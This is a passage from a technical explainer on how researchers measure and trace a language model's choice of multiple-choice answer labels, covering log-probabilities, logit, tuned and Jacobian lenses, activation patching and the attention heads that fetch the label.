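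These models date from 2023, but the problem persisted in newer ones. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid label. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this was true for only 9.5 per cent of questions. Starting the model's reply with a phrase announcing the answer raised the figure to 99.3 per cent. Phi-4 improved less, from 10.7 to 41.2 per cent.

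Much of the mismatch therefore concerns the form of the reply. Even without the opening phrase, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely label was correct 63.1 per cent of the time, so the label probabilities carried information about the answer while the model was about to write something else. The phrase raised this accuracy to 68.4 per cent. On several benchmarks, accuracy with the phrase was close to that of freely written answers, though, as with Llama 2 7B, similar accuracy doesn't prove that the answers were the same. The phrase also changes what the observer measures, because it stops the model from explaining or refusing before it answers.

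Even when the first token is a valid label, it may not be the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts with the article "A" and ends by choosing C. Someone who reads only the first token would wrongly record the answer as A.

The opening phrase also brought the probabilities closer to how often the answers were right. Cappelletti and colleagues grouped answers by probability and measured the gap between each group's probability and its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the average gap fell from about 21 to 13 percentage points. Even with the phrase, a label with a probability of 0.8 may be right noticeably more or less than 80 per cent of the time.

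### Probability outside the permitted answers

Evaluators often rescale the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they add up to 1. This hides how much probability the model gave to everything else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that quote a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to reply with a letter. The prompts then ask how many of 100 readers would answer the question correctly, and the permitted answers are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

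In one case, Qwen3-4B gave almost all the probability to the letter A and about five trillionths to the five numbers combined. Rescaling the numbers' probabilities to sum to one still produces what looks like an ordinary forecast. When the model could write freely, it answered the quoted question first and gave its forecast on the next line.

Guo and colleagues measured these forecasts with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the reader was correct gets a higher forecast than one where the reader was incorrect. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing, which gives 0.5. It rose to 0.62 when they started the reply with words that led into a number.

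A proposed measure, the option mass, is the sum of the probabilities of the tokens that can begin a permitted answer. If it is below one half, the model is more likely to start with something else. The observer should also check that the permitted answers begin with different tokens. In some cases they all began with the same space token, so a high option mass did not show which answer the model preferred.

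A low option mass is a warning, but comparing the options can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence score that asks a model whether its own answer to a trivia question is true. The usual version, which uses the probability of "True" alone, had an AUC of 0.47. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.86, although the two words together usually had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. Only testing against known answers can show whether such a comparison works.

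### What interfaces return

All of these methods work with an open-weight model. With other models, they depend on what the provider returns, which in OpenAI's case is at most the 20 log-probabilities per position mentioned earlier. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, compared several interfaces:

| Model | Log-probabilities available to the evaluators |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The 20 likeliest tokens |
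| o3-mini (reasoning model) | None |
| Claude 3.5 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | None |

Newer models have since replaced these, and providers can change their interfaces, so an observer has to check the documentation for the exact version. DeepSeek R1 also shows that the limit can come from the interface, since the model's weights are public.

The log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens are often enough. In MORABLES, the answer labels were consistently among GPT-4o's top 20, and PriDe needs only the labels' log-probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the labels in the top 20 also gives a minimum for the option mass. But many of Guo and colleagues' tests need the log-probability of a token the observer chooses, however unlikely it is. Full logits would provide this, but they can also reveal facts about a model's architecture, and providers have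 restricted access to them.

Limited access can distort comparisons between models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by length-normalized likelihood and closed-weight models, whose probabilities were unavailable, by their written answers. A gap between the two groups could therefore come partly from the difference in scoring. Using written answers for every model would avoid this, but would discard the extra information in the open-weight models' probabilities.

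Even log-probabilities from the same weights can vary with how the provider runs the model. Providers process several prompts together in a batch to save time. Abbas and colleagues found that, with one common 8-bit method, a small model's answer to a question could depend on which other questions were in the batch. In each of six models, the number of answers that changed when the batches were rearranged was between 57 and 119 per cent of the number changed by the 8-bit compression itself. Their 4-bit method didn't have this problem. An outside observer usually can't see the batch or the numerical format, so repeating the same request is the simplest way to find out how much the log-probabilities vary.

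## Following the answer label through the layers

The final logits show which label scored highest, but not at which layer its score rose above the others. An observer with access to the weights and internal states can check this after every layer. One method converts the state at an intermediate layer into scores over tokens. Another replaces that state with one from a different prompt to see whether the answer changes.

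### Reading the labels early

The residual stream at the final colon has the same length after every layer. An observer can therefore multiply any of these states by the output matrix, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This is vocabulary projection, better known as the logit lens. For layer $l$ and the last position $T$, it gives:

$$z^{l} = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_T^{l}), \qquad p^{l} = \text{softmax}(z^{l})$$

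$W_U$ is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before multiplying by $W_U$. After the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual logits. After layer 20, it gives the logits the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

The method works best in late layers. Earlier layers may store information in a form that later layers can use but the output matrix can't, so A may score low at layer 10 even if the model has already found the answer. Early readings can also be misleading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. At the final colon, such a reading would be another colon.

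Projection can also favor certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues compared each token's average probability at intermediate layers with its average at the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means, roughly, that the intermediate readings gave a typical token only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of its final probability. If "A" is one of the favored tokens, the model will seem to lean towards A on every question. An observer can detect this by placing the right answer on each of the four lines in turn.

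Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It first translates the intermediate state into the form that the output matrix expects:

$$z_{\text{tuned}}^{l} = W_U\,\text{norm}(A^{l} x_T^{l} + b^{l})$$

The tuned lens has a separate matrix $A^l$ and vector $b^l$ for each layer. Researchers train them on ordinary text so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, leaving the model unchanged. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. The directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens's predictions also tended to have a large effect on the model's own output.

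The tuned lens can show an answer letter before the model has produced it, because its training rewards any match with the final output. Suppose the state at layer 20 encodes only that the right answer is on the second line. If the lens has learned to translate this into the letter B, it will show B at that layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) similarly observed that when a prompt required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step. They found the plain logit lens more useful for inspecting internal computation.

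The choice of lens may not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the two on 100 yes-or-no prompts and found no sign that switching lenses significantly affected its results, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run.

### Swapping a state between two prompts

Projection only reads a state, so it can't show whether the model uses what the state contains. Activation patching changes the state and follows the effect through to the output. For the corn question, it needs two prompts that differ only in where yellow stands:

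1. Run the model with yellow on line B, and save the residual stream at the final colon after every layer.
2. Run it with yellow on line A, and record the logits of the labels.
3. Run the second prompt again, but after one chosen layer, overwrite the state at the final colon with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the new logits with those from the first two runs.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps for every layer.

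The model has to answer both original prompts correctly, or there is no right answer to carry over.

Researchers usually call the run that supplies the state "clean" and the run that receives it "corrupted". The names come from experiments in which the corrupted prompt lacks the information needed to answer, but here both prompts are answerable questions.

The outcome of a patch is easiest to compare across layers as a ratio, sometimes called faithfulness. Let $D$ be the logit of B minus the logit of A:

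$$F = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this measure, which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully brings back the clean behavior. The following logits are invented:

| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | $D$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
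| Corrupted: yellow on line A | 14 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| Clean: yellow on line B | 9 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Patch at one layer | 10.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| Patch that only does damage | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |

In the third row, the patch moves $D$ from −4 to 3.5, which is 7.5 of the 10 units between the two original runs. The model now outputs B, although the word on line B of its prompt is grey.

The last row shows a weakness of the ratio. The patch scores 0.40 because it removed the preference for A, but B's logit is still 10, so the saved state did nothing to support B. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of such false positives in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and recommend checking each answer's logit as well.

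When the patch replaces the whole residual stream at the final colon, the two ends of the curve are fixed. Before the first layer, that position holds only the vector for a colon, which is the same in both prompts, so $F$ is 0. After the last layer, the state there fully determines the output, so $F$ is 1. The experiment shows where $F$ rises between them. After a patch at a middle layer, the rest of the prompt still has yellow on line A, so the remaining layers could read the list again and restore A. If $F$ is still high, the answer was largely determined by that layer.

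### Measuring the effect in logits or probabilities

The same change in a logit can produce a large or negligible change in probability. If B has a probability of 0.2 per cent, adding 2 to its logit raises it to about 1.5 per cent. If B starts at 30 per cent, the same addition raises it to about 76 per cent. Judged by probability, a component that always adds 2 to B's logit would seem unimportant in the first case and decisive in the second.

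Measuring probabilities can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the score of the right name. In the corrupted run, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

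A layer can raise a token's logit without making the token more probable, because it can raise the logits of all tokens by the same amount. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore report both logits and probabilities.

### Layer 24 and layers 26 and 29

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied projection and patching to the best-performing model from each of three families: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. The questions came from three sets:

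| Questions | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,000 | Answer exam questions |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | Choose the most plausible continuation of a text |
| Colors | 105 | Give the label of a color stated in the prompt |

The corn question is from the Colors set. All the models tested could name the color every time when they answered in words, so a wrong letter on this set is a failure of label binding.

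Most of the prompts began with three solved examples. Each question had 12 versions, which combined four positions for the right answer with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X). For the internal analysis, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results describe how label binding works when it succeeds.

Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the right answer to another line and patched Olmo's state at the final colon. Patches before layer 24 did not change the predicted label, but patches at layer 24 and later layers did. Layer 24 also had the main effect on HellaSwag, with small effects at layers 22 and 23.

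They then patched the attention and feed-forward outputs separately and found that the attention part of layer 24 was mainly responsible. Testing its 32 heads one at a time on a subset of HellaSwag narrowed the effect to a single head.

Projection gives a different result for the same model. The label's score rises most at layers 26 and 29 on all three sets of questions. An observer who saw only these scores could easily conclude that Olmo chooses its answer at layer 26 or later.

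The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Patching tests whether a state contains information that determines the answer, in any form that later layers can use, while projection tests whether the state already raises the score of the right letter. Information about the answer can therefore arrive at layer 24 but not raise that letter's score until a few layers later.

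As a simplified example, suppose layer 24 adds 3 units to the residual stream along a direction that stands for "second line". The output matrix gives A and B equal scores along that direction, so projection shows no preference between them. At layer 29, a head responds to those 3 units by adding a vector that raises the logit of B. Patching the layer 24 state into another run also transfers the 3 units, so layer 29 raises the logit of B in that run too.

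Projection is therefore a poor guide to when the model settles on an answer, but it shows when the letter's score rises. Patching can miss this later rise because, once layer 24 has determined the outcome, patches at layers 25 to 32 all give roughly the same result.

The important layers in Olmo were largely the same for easy and hard questions, which suggests that one mechanism outputs the label whatever the subject. Llama and Qwen showed a similar pattern at other layers, so the number 24 is specific to Olmo. All these patches were at the final colon. Finding out how a model decides that yellow is right also requires patches at the tokens of the question and the options.

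### The second prompt determines what a patch can find

Moving yellow from line A to line B changes both its place and its label, so a patch between these prompts can't show which of the two the state encodes. To separate them, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right answer in the same place and changed the labels from letters to numbers:

| Difference between the prompts | Layer at which the patch takes effect in Olmo |
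|---|---|
| The right answer moves to another line, with labels A/B/C/D in both | 24 |
| The labels change from A/B/C/D to 1/2/3/4, with the right answer on the same line | 29 |

They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right answer and layer 29 the label at that position. If the right answer is on the second line in both prompts, the two states at layer 24 would contain the same position, and swapping them would change nothing. This would also explain the delay in the projected scores, because layer 24 would not yet encode a letter.

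The model might get from the position to the letter through a head at layer 29 that uses "second line" in its query, attends to the label on that line and copies it. Ordinary patching can't confirm this, because a change at layer 24 affects everything after it. Path patching, a variant that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, could confirm it, because the patch reaches only one chosen later component and all others still receive the original state. If the head at layer 29 depends on the position from layer 24, patching that connection should change which label the head copies.

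Another way to create the second prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its most important tokens. This is convenient, but Zhang and Nanda found that it can disrupt the mechanism under study. In the John and Mary sentences, some heads normally put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. With noise, the averages were 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names instead, the heads attended as strongly as before, but to the other name. Moving yellow to another line has the same advantage as swapping names, since the result is still a normal question.

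### Unusual labels arrive late

On the Q/Z/R/X prompts, projection shows Olmo and Qwen giving noticeable probability to A, B, C and D partway through the layers, even though none of these labels is in the prompt. The probability then shifts abruptly to the right label from the list, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Another set of random letters, O/E/B/P, gave the same result.

Patching supports this timing. When Wiegreffe and colleagues inserted states from Q/Z/R/X prompts into Olmo, the new label became clearly dominant only from layer 29 on. The A to D readings in the middle layers are therefore unlikely to be just a lens error.

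The detour did not occur with the labels 1/2/3/4, where A to D stayed at negligible probability. Lists in ordinary text are often numbered but rarely labeled Q, Z, R and X. Olmo may have learned to associate the first place in a list with A so strongly that it starts to prepare that letter before using the label in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this late correction could explain why some models struggle with unusual labels. Olmo has 32 layers in total and Qwen has 28, so few remain after the correction.

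Even with ordinary labels, projection showed that Qwen favoured A at layer 20, whichever answer was right. Wiegreffe and colleagues think this may be because A is a frequent token. From layer 22 on, Qwen treated the four letters similarly.

### What attention and feed-forward layers contribute

An observer can also project the output of each attention or feed-forward layer separately. In Olmo, both kinds of layer raise the logits of the labels sharply at layer 29. The feed-forward layers raise all four logits by about the same amount, so they make the model more likely to reply with a label but hardly affect which one. Attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 gives the right label its lead over the others.

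The feed-forward part of each layer has about 135 million parameters and the attention part about 67 million, so size doesn't explain this result. A more likely reason is that only attention heads can fetch information from the list of options.

In each layer, only one to four of Olmo's 32 heads give any label a noticeable score. Some of them favor particular letters, so the model doesn't use exactly the same components for all four labels. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier identified heads in Chinchilla that promote the right letter.

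Solved examples in the prompt mainly affect the form of the reply. With three examples, Olmo's last layers raise the logits of all the labels, but the right one's by much more, until it has nearly all the probability. Without examples, Olmo ranks the labels about as accurately, but the right label doesn't dominate the vocabulary, so an evaluator who compares only the four labels would see little difference.

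### When later components compensate

A component can matter more than a patching experiment suggests, because other components may compensate when it is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers disabled one attention layer while the model was recalling a fact, another attention layer increased its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that adds 2 to the right label's lead might lower the lead by only 0.6.

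In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same kind of compensation for individual heads in several families of models. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it came from the rescaling before the output matrix. If removing a head makes the residual stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow.

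Some heads may also carry the same information from the start. If two heads both bring "second line" to the final colon and either is enough, disabling one has no effect. Replacing one head's state with its state from another prompt gives the model two conflicting positions, and the result may fall anywhere between the two answers.

These problems limit what we can conclude about the single head in layer 24. Patching heads one at a time shows that this head has a strong effect, but other heads could still carry the answer if it failed. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the components are independent to some degree, because testing every combination would take far too long.

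Patching several layers together doesn't simply solve this. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was typically at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Such a result can't be assigned to any one layer in the group.

### When Olmo learns the format

Olmo's developers also published versions of the model saved during training, so Wiegreffe and colleagues could trace when label binding appears. They tested the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on Colors was close to chance after 80,000 training steps and close to 100 per cent after 100,000. The last version they examined had trained for about 652,000 steps, so the skill appeared roughly 12 to 15 per cent of the way through.

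Some versions that did well on Colors still did poorly on the harder questions. A low MMLU score from before step 80,000 might reflect unfamiliarity with the format as much as a lack of knowledge. After step 100,000, the format is a less likely cause. These step numbers come from a single training run, and another model could learn the format earlier or later.

Accuracy on Colors barely changed after that, but projection showed the right label's margin over the others growing. The margin was small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and later in training the right label had most of the probability. Even in the final version, the margins were smaller on questions that were harder for the model, including those it answered correctly.

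### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, introduced a successor to the logit lens in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens is based on the effect that a state has on later output. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if a number in an intermediate state changed slightly. The lens uses the average of this table over many texts and positions:

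$$J^{l} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_{\text{J}}^{l} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J^{l} x_T^{l})\big)$$

The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects on later positions ($t' > t$) as well as the current one. Replacing $J^l$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. The tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, but that matrix is fitted so that the result approximates the final output, whereas the Jacobian lens measures how changes to the state would affect the output.

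A high score for "B" doesn't necessarily mean that B is the likely next token, because the average includes later positions. *Silent Alarm* (2026) advises against reading the scores as next-token predictions, since they show what the model could output if the context called for it.

In an experiment close to answer selection, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They applied the lens at the colon just before the name. "Soccer" scored highly, and the model then answered "Soccer". When they replaced the part of the internal states along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

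They repeated this with 14 categories, such as animals and countries, each time choosing a new word that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88 per cent of trials, the swap moved the new word into the top five. The directions found by the lens therefore affect which answer the model gives, although reaching the top five is a weaker result than changing the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens's readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers and become predictions of the next token in the last few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. Layer 24 of Olmo is 75 per cent of the way through, so it would fall within the useful range if Olmo's range is similar. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, as labels such as A and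 B do.

Averaging may be a bigger problem for multiple-choice questions. If "second line" raises the score of B only when the prompt contains a labeled list, that effect could largely disappear in an average over ordinary text. The lens might then show the word "second", or nothing useful, at a layer where patching shows that the answer is already present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a variant, the J++-lens, that may help. It sorts the states at each layer into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group and combines the results. It is meant to detect hidden behavior added by further training, so whether it works better for answer labels is an open question.

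The website Neuronpedia hosts ready-made Jacobian lenses for open-weight models, so researchers don't have to compute the averages themselves. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used these lenses on Qwen and Llama models to look for traces of a model's original premise after the model had yielded to a majority of other agents. The available Gemma lens was made for the base model, so the study computed a new one for the version trained to follow instructions. It read the states at the last token of the prompt and counted a word as present if it was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens. Because a word can reach the top 100 by chance, the study also subtracted the rate at which an unrelated control word did so.

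## The attention heads that fetch the label

In Olmo, attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 gives the right label its lead. An analyst can find the individual heads responsible by splitting a label's final logit into the amounts each component adds. Lieberum and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in 2023 and found heads that fetch the right label from the list of options.

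### Splitting a logit into contributions

At the end of the prompt, the final residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector $x^0$ and the outputs $f_c$ of all the heads and feed-forward layers. Chinchilla divides this sum by its root mean square, $r$, and multiplies it by the output matrix. If $u_y$ is the row of that matrix for token $y$, the logit of $y$ is:

$$z_y = \frac{u_y \cdot x^0}{r} + \sum_c \frac{u_y \cdot f_c}{r}$$

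Each term in the sum is the direct contribution of one component, and researchers call this method direct logit attribution. It scores every component from a single run of the model. The analyst has to keep $r$ at its value from that run, even though removing a component would change it. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing one component usually changes $r$ very little, because the last few layers supply most of it. Removing components from those layers could change it much more.

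A component can raise a label's logit without favoring it over the other labels. To correct for this, the analyst subtracts the component's average contribution to A, B, C and D. Suppose a head makes these contributions:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Net contribution | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The head's net push towards B is 0.9. It raises B's logit by 1.2 more than any other label's, which multiplies B's probability relative to each of them by about 3.3. A component that added 1.5 to all four logits would have a net push of zero, even though it might be the reason the model replies with a letter at all. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary instead would count that component's effect, but it would also mix choosing a label with recognizing that the answer should be a label.

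### Forty-five components in Chinchilla

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so there are 5,200 heads and feed-forward layers to score. Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU subjects in which the model did particularly well. Their prompts contained no solved examples and ended with an opening bracket after "Answer:", so that the next token would be a bare letter. They averaged each head's and feed-forward layer's net contribution to the right label over 128 prompts.

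Less than 1 per cent of the components, 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers, accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. That figure excludes components that consistently worked against the right label. To check the list, the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on a prompt that had a different right answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the new answer.

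Most of the 13 feed-forward layers specialized in one or two letters. They contributed strongly when one of those letters was right, and did little or even harm when another was. The researchers sorted the heads into four rough kinds by where they attend from the final token:

| Kind of head | Where it attends | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The label of the right option | It copies the right label to the output |
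| Uniform | All four labels about equally | Its attention does not pick out an option |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed label | It cannot handle all four answers on its own |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | It may strengthen information that is already there |

The boundaries between these kinds of heads are not sharp. In an informal summary of the work, Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, mentions a head that attends to B if B is correct. Most single-letter heads attend to their letter whichever answer is right, so they can't find the answer alone, though several together might. Only the correct-letter heads follow the right answer across all four labels. One of them, head 62 in layer 40, had the largest direct contribution of any component.

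### Where the query comes from

The correct-letter heads attend to the labels, not to the option texts. This is surprising because each label comes before its text, so the state at B can't encode that B stands for yellow. The model could instead have copied each label onto the text that follows it and fetched the label from there. The query at the final token most likely carries the information about which label to fetch.

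Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find which components direct the correct-letter heads to the right label. They changed each component's contribution to these heads' queries and measured how much attention moved to the new right label. Of the six heads with the strongest effects, three attend to the last tokens of the right option's text. The researchers named these three heads, which are in layers 19, 24 and 26, content gatherers. They sometimes divide their attention between several options when the model seems uncertain. The other three heads attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and may clean up or strengthen the content gatherers' signal.

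Suppose "yellow" is on line B of the corn question. A content gatherer attends from the final token to the end of "yellow" and adds information about that option to the residual stream. In a later layer, a correct-letter head uses this information in its query, which matches the key at the label B. The value there encodes the letter, and the head adds a vector that raises the logit of B.

The representation of each letter's identity at its label grows stronger through the layers, mostly because of feed-forward layers after layer 15. These layers strengthen it at all four labels, whichever answer is right. The correct-letter heads don't all read it from the same directions in the residual stream, so no single feed-forward layer supplies them all.

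The same order of events would explain the Olmo results, where patches at layer 24 carried the position of the right answer and patches at layer 29 carried its label. But nobody has matched the heads of the two models one by one.

A head could also find the right label by elimination, without a content gatherer. The state at label C can encode whether option A or B was right, since both come earlier. A head would attend most to the right label if it ignored every label after the right answer and otherwise attended more to a label the more wrong options preceded it. With yellow on line B, it would ignore C and D, and it would attend more to B than to A because one wrong option precedes B and none precedes A. Lieberum and colleagues think that head 45 in layer 30 may use some variant of this method.

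### Direct and total effects

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the logits. A component's total effect also includes the changes it causes in later components, and measuring this requires activation patching. The content gatherer in layer 24 has a small direct effect but a large total effect, because it determines where the correct-letter heads attend. An analyst who relied on direct effects would therefore underrate one of the most important heads in the process.

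Conversely, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too high.

When B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, meaning that patching one of them alone usually made B less likely. The researchers suspect that backup components, which compensate for a changed head, distorted the measurements. Because of these problems, they did not use total effects to shorten their list, so some of the 45 may matter little on their own, even though patching all of them together works.

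### Three dimensions and the "Nth item"

To find out what the correct-letter heads match, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries at the final token and keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average over the prompts and a remainder, so that $q = \bar{q} + q'$ and $k = \bar{k} + k'$. The match score then has four parts:

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + q' \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot k' + q' \cdot k'$$

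The two parts with $\bar{k}$ are the same for every label, so they can't favor one. The part $\bar{q} \cdot k'$ could pick out the right label only if the label's key already marked it as right, and the measurements showed no sign of this. Only $q' \cdot k'$ identified the right answer.

The researchers then kept only three of the 128 directions in each head, the ones in which these remainders varied most. These accounted for about 65 to 80 per cent of the variation, and the heads worked just as well without the rest. In head 62 of layer 40, the keys formed four tight clusters, one for each label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each right answer pointed towards the matching cluster but were more spread out, perhaps because the model was less certain on some questions.

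Four cluster centers around their common average always fit into three dimensions, just as any three points fit on a flat sheet of paper, so the number three is not itself a discovery. The informative result is that the heads did not need the rest of their queries and keys.

The four clusters could stand for "first item", "second item" and so on, or for the letters A to D. To separate these readings, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and built new attention patterns from only the three directions they had found with A to D. They inserted the attention from a prompt with a different right answer and measured how far the model's loss on that new answer fell:

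| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| New separators between options, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels | About a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | No apparent contribution from these heads |

The directions seem to encode both the place in the list and the letter, since random letters worked less well than A to D but did not fail completely. With new labels, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but lay closer to the average, which weakens the match.

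The result for numbers is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly with them even without patching. In an informal check, the values at the numbers seemed intact, but the heads barely attended to them. Simple token counting probably doesn't explain the original matches, since the researchers swapped attention between prompts of different lengths, with the labels at different token positions.

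Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe a correct-letter head in a few lines of code that find the number of the right item, find the label with that number, and raise its logit. They call this description correct only to a first approximation, because the code can't represent how the match weakens when the labels change. Nanda guesses that such features are messy in models of all sizes, in which case researchers could study the mess in smaller models.

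### What an attention weight proves

A large attention weight can have little effect if the value vector is short. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Lieberum and colleagues therefore sorted their heads by value-weighted attention, which is the weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with a similar correction based on the length of the transformed vectors.

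Even a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the answer. Researchers were arguing about how much attention explains before anyone studied correct-letter heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that classify texts and answer questions. One model rated a film review as negative and gave much of its attention to the word "waste". They found different attention weights that emphasized "was" and produced practically the same rating. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

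They also compared attention with a gradient-based measure of how strongly each word affects the output. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They concluded that a heat map of attention does not reliably show which words are responsible for an output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights cannot vary freely in a trained model, because another part of the model computes them. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that part by shuffling the weights or running an automated search for new ones on each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative does not make the original meaningless.

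Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same outputs as the original model with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention patterns were less extreme than those from Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, this network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words.

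Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach similar outputs with quite different attention, and they cautioned anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Some of the original tasks were also poor tests, because a model could do almost as well with equal attention weights. On one set of news articles, it scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with ordinary attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes a later argument that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

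The models in this dispute were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information along. The state at "was" could therefore already reflect the whole review, so moving attention there might change little. In a correct-letter head, the values at the four labels contain different letters, so moving attention from A to B changes which letter the head copies.

Lieberum and colleagues tested this by inserting attention patterns from other prompts while leaving the values unchanged. The output moved towards the new correct label, so attention in these heads helps determine the answer. The evidence for this comes from changing the attention, and a picture of the original attention weights could not have provided it.

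### Reading an answer from a single head

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, used attention heads to answer questions directly. They took a head's query at the final token and its key at the line break after each option, and chose the option with the highest match:

$$S(i) = q_{\text{final}} \cdot k_{\text{line break } i}$$

This score uses the queries and keys from before the model applies its position encoding, which rotates them according to their place in the text. The score can therefore favor a different option than the ordinary attention weight does. The line break is a convenient place to read from because it comes after both the label and the option text.

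For each set of 10,000 questions, they selected the best head on 5 per cent and tested it on the rest. The prompts contained no solved examples. They included two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never right. These are some of the results:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy of the model's label | Accuracy of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
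| Llama 3.1 8B | HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |
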